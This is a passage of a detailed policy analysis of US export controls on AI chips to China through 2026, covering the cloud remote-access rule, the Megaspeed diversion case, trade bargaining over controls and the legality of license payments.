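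Some Chinese companies have used American chips abroad. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* cites iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company that rented access to Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, through third parties. BIS had put iFlytek on its Entity List in 2019. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for organizations that could not import the chips.

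### What Biden did about it

The Biden administration's main step was the headquarters test of October 2023, which kept Chinese groups from freely buying chips through their foreign subsidiaries. The test did not stop them from renting chips owned by an unrelated company. BIS knew about this gap at the time but only asked for more comments.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers, and the foreign companies that resell their services, to verify who their foreign customers were. They would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Trump had called for the identity checks in an order he signed on the last full day of his first term, and Biden had called for the reports in his 2023 order on safe AI.

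The proposal would have given the government information about rentals without generally forbidding them. A provider that identified a Chinese customer could have kept serving it unless the commerce secretary ordered otherwise. The proposal also did not cover foreign cloud companies that bought Nvidia chips and rented them out under their own names. *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (The Asia Group, December 2024) said the Commerce Department might update the proposal by the end of that year, but Biden left office without a final rule.

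The AI Diffusion Rule would have made trusted foreign data center operators list their customers, but the government never enforced it. When Trump took office, a Chinese company could still rent as many American chips as an operator would provide.

### Did the headquarters test lapse?

BIS's announcement in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule also raised doubts about whether the headquarters test still applied to the stronger class of chips. In 2023, BIS had put the test in a section of its regulations on how buyers use chips, where it covered both controlled classes. The Diffusion Rule moved the test for the stronger class into its new worldwide license requirement, so exporters could argue that the test for that class had been suspended along with the rule.

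This mattered most in countries such as Malaysia, where buyers generally had not needed a license before the Diffusion Rule. If the test no longer applied there, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could buy Blackwell chips without a license.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected this interpretation in guidance issued on May 31, 2026, writing that the license requirement still applied because it predated the Diffusion Rule. The decision not to enforce that rule covered only sales to companies with neither their headquarters nor an ultimate parent in China or another listed country. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) therefore advised exporters to keep applying for licenses unless an exception was available.

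BIS had a good argument. If the test had lapsed only for the stronger class, a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia would have needed a license for weaker chips but not for Blackwells, which BIS can hardly have intended. But BIS had caused the confusion itself by moving the test, and it took more than a year to resolve.

In the same guidance, BIS told "bona fide" data center operators that, until further notice, they did not have to stop using or servicing chips because of the guidance. It also directed companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations. These provisions suggest that BIS thought some chips might already have gone to Chinese subsidiaries without licenses. In June, the press reported that Trump officials had the same worry.

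The guidance settled who could buy chips abroad, but Chinese companies could still rent them. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security set conditions on remote access, but only for chips sold under the H200 policy. The broader question of data centers outside China remained open until November.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS issued its rule on remote access on November 16, and the rule took effect three days later. It requires a license to send a chip to a data center anywhere outside the United States if the sender knows that the data center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. BIS still does not regulate every rental of computing power.

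The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a significant amount as more than 12 million TPP in total. The license requirement covers direct and indirect access to chips in either of the two controlled classes. Nvidia's H20 falls just outside both, so it does not appear to be covered.

Several provisions make the rule broader than a simple check at the time of sale. Morrison Foerster lists three of them:

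- A data center that starts renting chips to Chinese companies after it receives them needs a license if it goes over the threshold. This applies even if the current owner had no part in the original export.
- BIS adds together the computing power of "linked" data centers, meaning sites that share resources and balance work across a network.
- The rule still covers American chips after a foreign company builds them into its own servers. BIS normally exempts some foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but it does not allow that exemption here.

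Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". Cutting off future chips is a serious threat to a cloud company, because its customers will expect newer ones. The threat also lets BIS influence data centers whose chips left the United States long ago.

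The treatment of existing data centers may cause legal disputes. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "significant but contestable". Companies that relied on the 2009 opinion have reason to contest them because BIS told the industry for years that cloud computing was outside its rules. They can comment until January 19, 2027, about a month before existing providers need licenses.

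The rule also does not seem to cover chips that stay in the United States, even if a Chinese company rents them, because BIS wrote it for overseas data centers. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would expand BIS's authority over access through the cloud, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

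### How much is 12 million TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

A data center reaches the threshold with only about 333 B200s, or about 200 of the later GB300s, which would fill fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The number needed will fall as chips improve.

The threshold is low compared with what the biggest training runs need. A data center with 758 H100s would need more than four years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, the amount the AI Diffusion Rule used to identify the strongest models. It could train less demanding models much sooner. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Nvidia made the H800 for China with the same TPP as the H100 but slower connections between chips. The same work would take about five months on 758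 H100s.

A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power for research, for smaller models and for serving a moderate number of customers. BIS's limit is less than half the one Biden officials had set for small purchases by companies in most countries. Under their AI Diffusion Rule, a university in India could have bought 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. The difference shows how much less BIS trusts Chinese users than other foreign ones, but data centers can apply for a license to exceed the new threshold.

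BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or videos for people on social media. Large Chinese internet companies use AI chips for this work in their foreign businesses, so the exemption lets data centers keep some valuable customers. BIS reasoned that recommender systems "do not pose the same national security threat" as advanced models. But the same chips can do both kinds of work, so whether the exemption applies depends on what customers run.

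### Five countries with a new license requirement

A separate part of the rule requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, no matter who the final customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

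Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this license if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A Malaysian cloud company therefore has to wait for BIS to approve its Nvidia chips, while an American competitor in Malaysia can receive them without a license.

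The American company still needs a license to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, but it has an advantage over local firms in serving all its other customers. This is partly for security, since US officials can more easily investigate and punish American companies. It also helps American companies win the cloud business in Southeast Asia, which fits the administration's aim of having other countries build on American technology.

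The same distinction could make the rule less popular abroad. Malaysia, Singapore and the others can keep buying American AI services, but their own companies now face more paperwork than American ones.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The rule came out during a dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China in violation of export controls, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

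In a joint statement, the Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. American agents and Singapore police then inspected the company, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. Singapore has separately investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through the country to Malaysia.

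*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a different suspicion, that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Sending restricted chips to China without a license would have broken the rules, but renting them out from Malaysia before November 2026 would not necessarily have done so, even if the customers were Chinese. BIS later put Megaspeed companies on its Entity List, an administrative decision that did not require a conviction.

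Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. His resignation does not show that he or Nvidia broke export rules.

It also does not explain why the administration wanted a rule. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* had reported in August that officials were preparing one. Just before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer criticism of its record. The controversy may therefore have affected the rule's timing more than its basic idea.

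Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not claim to have written the rule. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." A public disagreement between the agencies' leaders suggested that Treasury and National Security Council officials wanted to move faster than the Commerce Department.

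### Is the rule a return to denial?

BIS's reasoning is much closer to denial than its January explanation of the H200 policy was. It wrote that the new restrictions would "undermine" Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, and it also mentioned running models. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" that will help protect the American lead in AI.

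BIS called the rule a "logical extension" of the headquarters test, but the rule is less strict than that reasoning suggests. BIS reviews applications to rent chips to Chinese companies more favorably than applications to sell them chips in the same country. The table compares a Chinese company's options in December 2026.

| What the company wants to do | Does the supplier need a license? | Review policy |
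|---|---|---|
| Buy H200s for use in China | Yes | Case by case, if the exporter meets the January conditions |
| Buy Blackwells for use in China | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Buy Blackwells for its own data center in Malaysia | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Rent more than 12 million TPP of Blackwells in Malaysia | Yes | Case by case |
| Rent a smaller amount in Malaysia | Not for the rental, though a non-American data center needs one to buy the chips | None for the rental |
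| Run a commercial recommender system on rented chips abroad | Not for the rental | None for the rental |

A Chinese developer can train the same model whether it rents Blackwells or buys them, so treating a large rental more favorably than a sale would make little sense if the only aim were to keep computing power from China. The new threshold is also far below the computing power of some sales that BIS has approved. By May 2026, BIS had cleared 75,000 H200s for Tencent, with about a hundred times the computing power that now triggers a license requirement abroad.

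The case for treating rentals differently from sales is stronger if the government wants influence over Chinese developers. A data center owner can end a rental immediately, while a chip in Shanghai keeps working even after the United States stops selling more. Rental could also keep Chinese developers using Nvidia's software without putting the chips in China. On this view, officials who accept the market-share argument should prefer renting to selling, if they can see who the customers are and stop the service when necessary.

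That last condition matters because the United States usually controls neither the data center nor the country it is in. Washington would have to persuade the data center's owner to cut off a customer, perhaps by threatening to withhold new chips. Even then, the customer would keep any model it had already trained and downloaded. Renting chips to Chinese companies therefore gives Washington more influence than selling them would, but not much protection against the military uses that BIS describes.

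In the press release, BIS also gave a commercial aim, saying the United States was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate purposes. This statement, the recommender exemption, and the easier terms for American companies suggest that officials wanted to restrict the most sensitive Chinese uses while keeping some of the business. Case-by-case review lets them decide later how much to allow.

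### Will BIS be able to enforce it?

In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology argued that controlling remote access by law would require stricter checks on customers. The November rule takes this approach by requiring data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including whether they have any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

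Checking who uses a chip remotely is harder than checking where it is. An inspector can count the chips in a Malaysian data center but cannot tell from their serial numbers who uses them over the network. BIS must rely heavily on the operator's records, and the operator may earn a lot of money from the customers it is supposed to investigate. The rule also depends on whether a company had "knowledge" of a forbidden use, which is easier to prove when the contract is with a well-known Chinese company than when the service passes through a long chain of providers.

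Outside China, BIS can ask friendly governments to help it inspect data centers, as it did in Singapore, and operators that hope to buy the next generation of chips have a strong reason to cooperate. It lacks these advantages with the H200s in China. The Megaspeed case shows the limits of this help. Commerce began its investigation in 2024 and added the related companies to the Entity List only in November 2026, which is enough time to train several models in a rented data center.

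If BIS enforces the rule and refuses most applications, Chinese companies will have fewer ways to get American computing power while Beijing is also holding back imports of the H200. They could press their government to let in more Nvidia chips, or they could order more chips from Huawei.

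## Did chip controls become something to trade or charge for?

Biden officials said security controls were not up for negotiation. Under Trump, some have become part of trade bargaining with China, and the government has begun to charge for certain licenses. But Trump's own administration had added most of the restrictions he has traded away, and the payments have probably raised less than $1 billion.

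### Biden's refusal to negotiate

In Beijing on August 28, 2023, Commerce Secretary Raimondo told her Chinese counterpart that there was "no room to compromise or negotiate" on national security. Chinese officials asked her on that trip to loosen technology controls, and she refused. Seven weeks later BIS tightened the chip thresholds, even though Biden was due to meet Xi Jinping in California the following month.

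Biden was more flexible with export restrictions that didn't involve chips. In November 2023, the day after that meeting, his administration took a Chinese police forensics institute off the Entity List, where the first Trump administration had put it in 2020 over abuses against Uyghurs. The State Department acknowledged that the removal was linked to China's promise to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl. So Biden did trade an export restriction for something unrelated, but that restriction covered only one institute and had been imposed over human rights.

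Biden's refusal to trade chip controls also had a downside. In December 2024, the day after BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. All three have military and electronic uses. The ban was still in force when Biden left office.

### Chip-design software and the H20

Trump had bargained over export controls before. In 2018, after an appeal from Xi, he had the Commerce Department lift a ban on American sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that had violated US sanctions. ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty.

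In Geneva in May 2025, the United States and China agreed to cut the tariffs they had raised that spring. American officials also expected China to release more rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. When shipments stayed slow, the administration imposed new license requirements, including one for chip-design software. Engineers need this software to lay out and check the billions of transistors on an advanced chip, and Synopsys, Cadence and a software unit of Siemens dominate the Chinese market for it. At about the same time, officials required licenses for ethane, a gas used to make plastics, saying China's military might use it.

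Negotiators reached a new agreement in London in June. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the United States had imposed measures when the rare earths were not coming, and that it would remove them "in a balanced way". On July 2, BIS told the software suppliers that they no longer needed licenses. The requirement had lasted less than six weeks. Lutnick's explanation strongly suggests that the software restriction was a bargaining tool.

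The H20 is a less clear case, because officials first justified restricting it in April by the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths. In July, after the administration agreed to license H20 sales, he called the H20 "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", and Lutnick said the sales were part of the deal on rare-earth magnets. Getting magnets from China does not reduce the supercomputer risk, so officials either no longer took that risk very seriously or accepted it in return for the magnets.

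China also may not have wanted the H20 much, since its regulators soon turned against the chip. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Beijing wanted the US to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory, but the administration kept them.

### The affiliates rule

BIS names companies on the Entity List one at a time, so a listed company could often buy American goods through a subsidiary that BIS had not named. The affiliates rule, published in the Federal Register on September 30, 2025, was meant to close this gap. It automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. The rule added stakes together, so a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 20% by another would be restricted even if BIS had not listed it.

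The rule reached as far as Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, because its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia on the day the rule was published, citing concerns about how its owner was running it. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers in several countries began to run short of chips.

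On October 9, China announced much broader export controls on rare earths, which applied far beyond its borders. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, then met Xi in South Korea at the end of the month. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists what each side agreed to do. China would suspend the October controls, issue general licenses for rare earths, gallium and germanium, let Nexperia's Chinese plant resume trade, and buy American soybeans. The United States would, among other things, suspend the affiliates rule for one year, starting on November 10, 2025.

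BIS gave no security reason for the suspension in its notice. It said only that it would keep evaluating American interests in these unlisted affiliates, and it estimated that exporters would file 245 fewer license applications during the year. That estimate understates the effect the rule would have had, because many suppliers would have stopped selling to affected customers instead of applying.

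The restrictions were supposed to return automatically on November 10, 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, when the wider trade truce is due to end. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), China likewise suspended for another two months its ban on selling 16 American organizations goods with both civilian and military uses.

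For now, BIS still has to find and name each subsidiary it wants to restrict. When it acted against Megaspeed and related firms on November 23, it listed seven companies separately.

### What the 2026 summits settled on chips

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, and none of the meetings produced a published agreement on chip controls.

The first meeting was in Beijing in May. Jensen Huang joined the American delegation at the last minute, which raised hopes for Nvidia's sales. But US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides had not discussed chip export controls, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Trump's account changed. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, he first said that the issue "didn't come up" and that China had decided against buying H200s because it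 wanted to develop its own chips. But The Star's headline was *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). Both statements could be true if he and Xi discussed whether China would buy the chips, which Greer said was up to China, but not whether Washington would allow more sales.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths among the results in Beijing, but not chips. It describes a new Board of Trade to manage trade in "non-sensitive goods", which seems to exclude advanced chips.

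After Xi's visit to Washington in September, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reported an extension of the truce, a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but again nothing on chip controls. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) notes that the extension was for only two months and pushed technology restrictions and rare earths into the next round of talks.

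The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after BIS issued its rule on remote access. China's foreign ministry had called the rule economic coercion and said it departed from what the two countries had agreed. Huge disagreements over chips remained, but the leaders were warm in public (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures, and its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire later that month (China Money Network, 2026, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*). Analysts quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (AsiaOne, 2026) thought Trump had gained little from the three summits.

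The timing of the remote access rule is good evidence that the truce did not rule out new chip controls, because Trump could have waited a week if he had only wanted a smooth summit.

### Did the truce delay enforcement?

But the administration had waited months before the rule came out. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on November 5, and that the Commerce Department did not carry it out. At the November meeting, Lutnick reportedly warned that the restrictions would "start a trade war with China". The account relies on unnamed officials, and a Commerce spokesperson denied its claim that Bessent had confronted Lutnick.

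Trump gave the account some support on November 16. Asked about the dispute as he left for Asia, he suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to ABC News. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports* reports that he also said relations were very good and that he understood "both sides of it".

He was speculating about someone else's motives, so the remark does not prove why Commerce delayed. But he treated protecting relations with China as a legitimate reason not to enforce a security control, and Raimondo had ruled that out in 2023. The Financial Times had already reported in July 2025 that officials were avoiding tough export measures for fear of upsetting trade talks.

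Officials publish nothing when they leave a company off the Entity List for six months, and the company can keep buying. This kind of bargaining is therefore much harder to see than the suspension of the affiliates rule, for which BIS published a notice with dates and a legal citation.

### How the payments were supposed to work

In August 2025, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, including the H20. He said he had asked for 20% and Huang had negotiated it down. Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" that might be extended to other industries.

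The government never seems to have settled how it would collect the money. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected to receive 15% or more but had not published a regulation requiring it. The company also warned that such a request might expose it to lawsuits. By late October it had earned about $50 million from licensed H20 sales, so 15% would have come to $7.5 million. AMD reported about $390 million in Chinese sales of its MI308 chip in the last quarter of 2025, and 15% of that is $58.5 million. Neither company appears to have disclosed a payment.

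For the H200, officials replaced the share of revenue with an import tariff. Trump's proclamation of January 14, 2026, imposed 25% on chips within two narrow ranges of performance:

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First range | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| Second range | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

The proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, research and several other domestic uses, so the tariff falls mainly on chips passing through the US on their way abroad. When a chip bound for China arrives for its laboratory test, Customs charges the importer 25% of the declared value, and the chip then leaves under its export license. The US normally refunds most of an import duty when the goods are exported again. The proclamation rules out that refund; if it had allowed one, the tariff would have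 raised almost nothing.

### What was paid

The government has not published how much it collected, but Nvidia's accounts allow a rough upper estimate. If the declared value equaled the sale price, the licensed Hopper sales that Reuters reported for the quarter ended in October 2026, and the maximum for the quarter before, would have produced:

25% × $2.4 billion = $600 million

25% × $0.89 billion ≈ $220 million

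That makes roughly $820 million over six months, about what the federal government spends in an hour. The amount could be lower, since the customs value of a chip may be less than what the Chinese buyer pays. It could be higher if companies paid the tariff on chips they have not yet sold. Any of the H200s stored in Hong Kong that came through the United States would already have been taxed.

The potential revenue was much larger. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, the 879,868 chips approved by May would have brought in $5.5 billion to $6.6 billion. Critics worry that a government that earns money only when it grants a license has a reason to grant too many. But by the same calculation, approving everything exporters requested would in theory have brought in more than $21 billion, and BIS approved only a quarter of it, so revenue was evidently not the main factor in its decisions.

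The payments also do little for either proposed purpose of chip controls. An H200 is just as useful to a Chinese developer after Nvidia has paid a tariff on it, so the payment does not help with denial. Nor does it help American companies win customers from Huawei, since it either raises the price of an American chip or, as has happened so far, reduces the seller's profit. The best argument for charging is that taxpayers may as well get a share if the government is going to allow the sales anyway.

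### Are the payments legal?

Under the Constitution, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has applied this strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it unanimously struck down a harbor charge on exports of just 0.125% of the cargo's value. The government called the charge a fee for using the ports, but the Court disagreed because the amount depended on the value of the goods, not on how much a ship used the harbor. A 15% share of a chip's revenue has even less connection to any service BIS provides.

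But the constitutional argument is weaker for the H20. The Constitution's ban on export taxes covers goods exported "from any State", and a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to China never enters a US state.

The Export Control Reform Act may be the bigger obstacle. It forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application and makes no exception for foreign-made goods. The government could argue that the 15% was a voluntary payment out of later sales, so it was not a fee for considering an application. Trump weakened that argument by saying he had asked for the money as a condition of approval.

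When reporters asked about the 15% in August 2025, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the Commerce Department was still working out "the legality of it" and the mechanics. For the H200, the import tariff is in effect the administration's answer to those questions. The constitutional ban covers taxes on exports, not imports, and BIS does not charge the tariff for handling an application. Trump imposed it under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.

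This is a stronger legal position, though a court might look at how the whole arrangement works. BIS requires the chips to enter the country, and Customs taxes them on entry and doesn't refund the tax when they leave. Because the chips are in the United States before they go to China, they also fit the words "exported from any State" better than the H20 did. The official finding was that America depends too much on foreign chips, yet the tariff exempts most of the chips Americans use.

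No court appears to have ruled on either payment. Nvidia and AMD have the clearest right to sue the government, but both want more licenses from it, so the legal question may stay open for years.

Some members of Congress also objected to the principle. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, said in August 2025 that the 15% charge signalled to China and America's allies that US security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, also warned against a precedent that would reward the government for licensing sales to China.

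### Can a traded control buy security?

The case for bargaining is that chip controls protect only one part of national security. Fighter jets, missiles and cars all need rare-earth magnets, and China makes about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In May 2025, Ford shut a Chicago factory for a week because it could not get enough magnets. New mines and magnet plants take years to build. If lifting a restriction on chip-design software gets China to ship magnets in the meantime, the United States may be safer overall, even if Chinese chip designers benefit.

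How good the exchange was depends on what the United States gave up, and here the record is better than critics usually allow.

| Restriction | Imposed | Eased | What China agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| License for chip-design software | May 2025 | July 2025 | More rare-earth exports |
| License for the H20 | April 2025 | July 2025, when officials promised licenses | More rare-earth exports, according to Bessent and Lutnick |
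| Affiliates rule | September 2025 | Suspended from November 2025 | Suspension of the October 2025 rare-earth controls, among other steps |
| Denial of the H200 | Under Biden's 2023 thresholds | January 2026 | No published commitment |

The first three restrictions did not exist when Trump took office. Giving them up mostly returned policy to where Biden had left it, and Trump also obtained a suspension of China's mineral ban, which was still in place when Biden left office. The H200 restriction was the only major Biden-era chip control in the table, and the United States published no Chinese concession in return for loosening it. Reuters refers to a licensing agreement "negotiated by Washington and Beijing", but Trump announced the decision as something he had told Xi about. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Junmin Wang, a sociologist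 at the University of Memphis, describes the easing of H200 controls and China's suspension of its mineral controls as steps in a mutual de-escalation. That may be right, but no one has published terms for such an exchange.

The defense is weaker on what the United States got in return. In November 2025 the White House said that China's general licenses amounted to "the de facto removal" of the mineral controls it had imposed since 2023. Six months later the White House announced that China would address American concerns about rare earth shortages. By September, US officials said deliveries were still falling short. The United States has now bargained over the same metals at least three times.

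China answered the affiliates rule with mineral controls, and the United States suspended the rule within six weeks. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude from this bargain that retaliation would also work against the next American restriction, and their threat of countermeasures over the remote access rule suggests that they have. Biden's refusal to negotiate did not prevent retaliation, but it gave China less reason to expect retaliation to work.

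US concessions also have more lasting effects than China's. China can stop shipping magnets at any time. The United States can restore a license requirement just as quickly, but it cannot take back an H200 already in a Chinese data center, or a processor that engineers finished designing while the software was available. This is a reason to keep chips out of the negotiations and bargain instead with restrictions that can be lifted for a few months with little lasting effect.

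## Who in Washington favors sales and who favors denial?

The Trump administration produced both the H200 rule and the remote access rule because different officials were responsible for each. The Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler, carried out Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule after Commerce had gone months without acting against suspected diversion. Nearly all of these officials would sell China some AI chips and withhold others, and Congress is pushing harder for denial than most of them are.

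### The White House AI office

David Sacks was the main advocate of sales inside the White House in 2025. He argued that Huawei would take any market Nvidia left, and he opposed attempts by Congress to limit the president's choices. In January 2026 he endorsed a post on X claiming that Trump's opponents were behind the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to restrict chip sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill overwhelmingly a few days later. Yet even Sacks accepted some limits, since he had signed the action plan that called for denying advanced computing power to adversaries.

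Sacks has since left the post, and accounts of the 2026 disputes rarely mention his old office. Caputo and Curi name no one from it among those who met Trump on November 5 to discuss chip diversion. Trump telephoned one technology adviser, Elon Musk, who supported tighter controls. Jensen Huang, who according to Caputo and Curi had largely convinced Trump and Lutnick that selling weaker chips was good for national security, resigned from Nvidia soon afterward. The market-share argument therefore had fewer powerful advocates by the time the remote access rule came out.

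### Commerce under Lutnick and Kessler

Lutnick has not always favored sales. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that he, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had all advised Trump against letting Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China. Lutnick had already said that July that he wanted to sell China only Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

His department was much more willing to sell the H200. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a report by The Information that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Two of the three people with knowledge of the matter said he sometimes told staff to approve exports over the objections of other departments.

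This would not necessarily have broken any rules. Under a 1995 executive order, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy also review license applications. When the departments disagree, a committee chairman appointed by the commerce secretary decides. A department that loses can appeal to more senior officials, then to the cabinet and finally to the president. Commerce can therefore get its way unless another department appeals.

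An Nvidia spokesperson described a slower process, telling the Associated Press that review and licensing had taken more than half a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since an official has more reason to hurry staff when applications are moving slowly. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that the State Department was holding out for tougher conditions on H200 sales. Kessler's bureau, BIS, approved only about a quarter of the chips that exporters requested up to May.

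The evidence on remote access and diversion is more damaging to Commerce. *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts a New York Times report about Oracle's $7 billion deal to lease chips to the Chinese company Tencent. When other officials approached Oracle about canceling the deal, Kessler said Lutnick objected because it would stop the shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Even if they were only H100s, those chips would have more than 130 times the computing power that a data center abroad can now provide to Chinese companies without a license.

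Rogelberg also mentions that Lutnick decided not to put about 100 companies on the Entity List, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* that when other officials warned Kessler about Megaspeed, he replied, "That's a decision for the secretary." They found that Commerce had added no companies to the list in more than a year.

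Lutnick reportedly held back because he thought new restrictions would start a trade war, which is a different argument from the one about market share. Someone who thinks chip sales harm American security could also hold off on new controls to protect a truce, so reports of Lutnick's resistance are weak evidence that he had adopted the market-share argument as a general doctrine.

### Treasury, State and the National Security Council

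Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became the administration's most outspoken critic of the Commerce Department in November 2026, although he had not consistently supported denial. In 2025 he called the H20 a negotiating chip, and in November of that year he said China might be able to buy Blackwells once Nvidia had moved several generations ahead.

On November 13, 2026, Bessent complained on CNBC that China was getting too much. Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026) quotes him as saying Trump had made it "very clear" that China should not receive "any Nvidia chips above H100s". That seems inconsistent with a policy that allows H200 sales, though the two chips have the same TPP.

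A week later, Bessent made his position on the H200 clear. He told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that remote access had been curtailed, so older chips needed no further restrictions, according to Broadband Breakfast. A BIS spokesperson defended the H200 program the same day. Treasury and Commerce had spent the month disagreeing about diversion and remote access, but they took much the same position on selling H200s directly to China.

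Bessent sees the H200 as an older chip that the government can license, count and tax, while a Blackwell in a Malaysian data center gives a Chinese company the latest technology without that oversight or revenue. This distinction explains much of why the two rules can coexist. The weakness of his position is that 75,000 licensed H200s can train a more capable model than a few thousand rented Blackwells.

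Rubio seems closer to denial. As secretary of state and Trump's national security adviser, he has led both the State Department and the National Security Council throughout the dispute. Curi and Caputo report that he oversaw an intelligence memo about Megaspeed, which Lutnick received in May 2026, shortly before Trump's trip to Beijing. Officials from the White House and the intelligence agencies had been urging Commerce to act since the fall of 2025.

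### The dispute of November 2026

According to Caputo and Curi, Bessent, Rubio, Greer and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth all opposed Lutnick at a White House meeting on November 5. The group then went to see Trump. When Lutnick warned of a trade war, the others answered that China was already doing what he feared. Trump told them, "Let's get it done." Outside the Oval Office, Lutnick said he would develop some options and come back.

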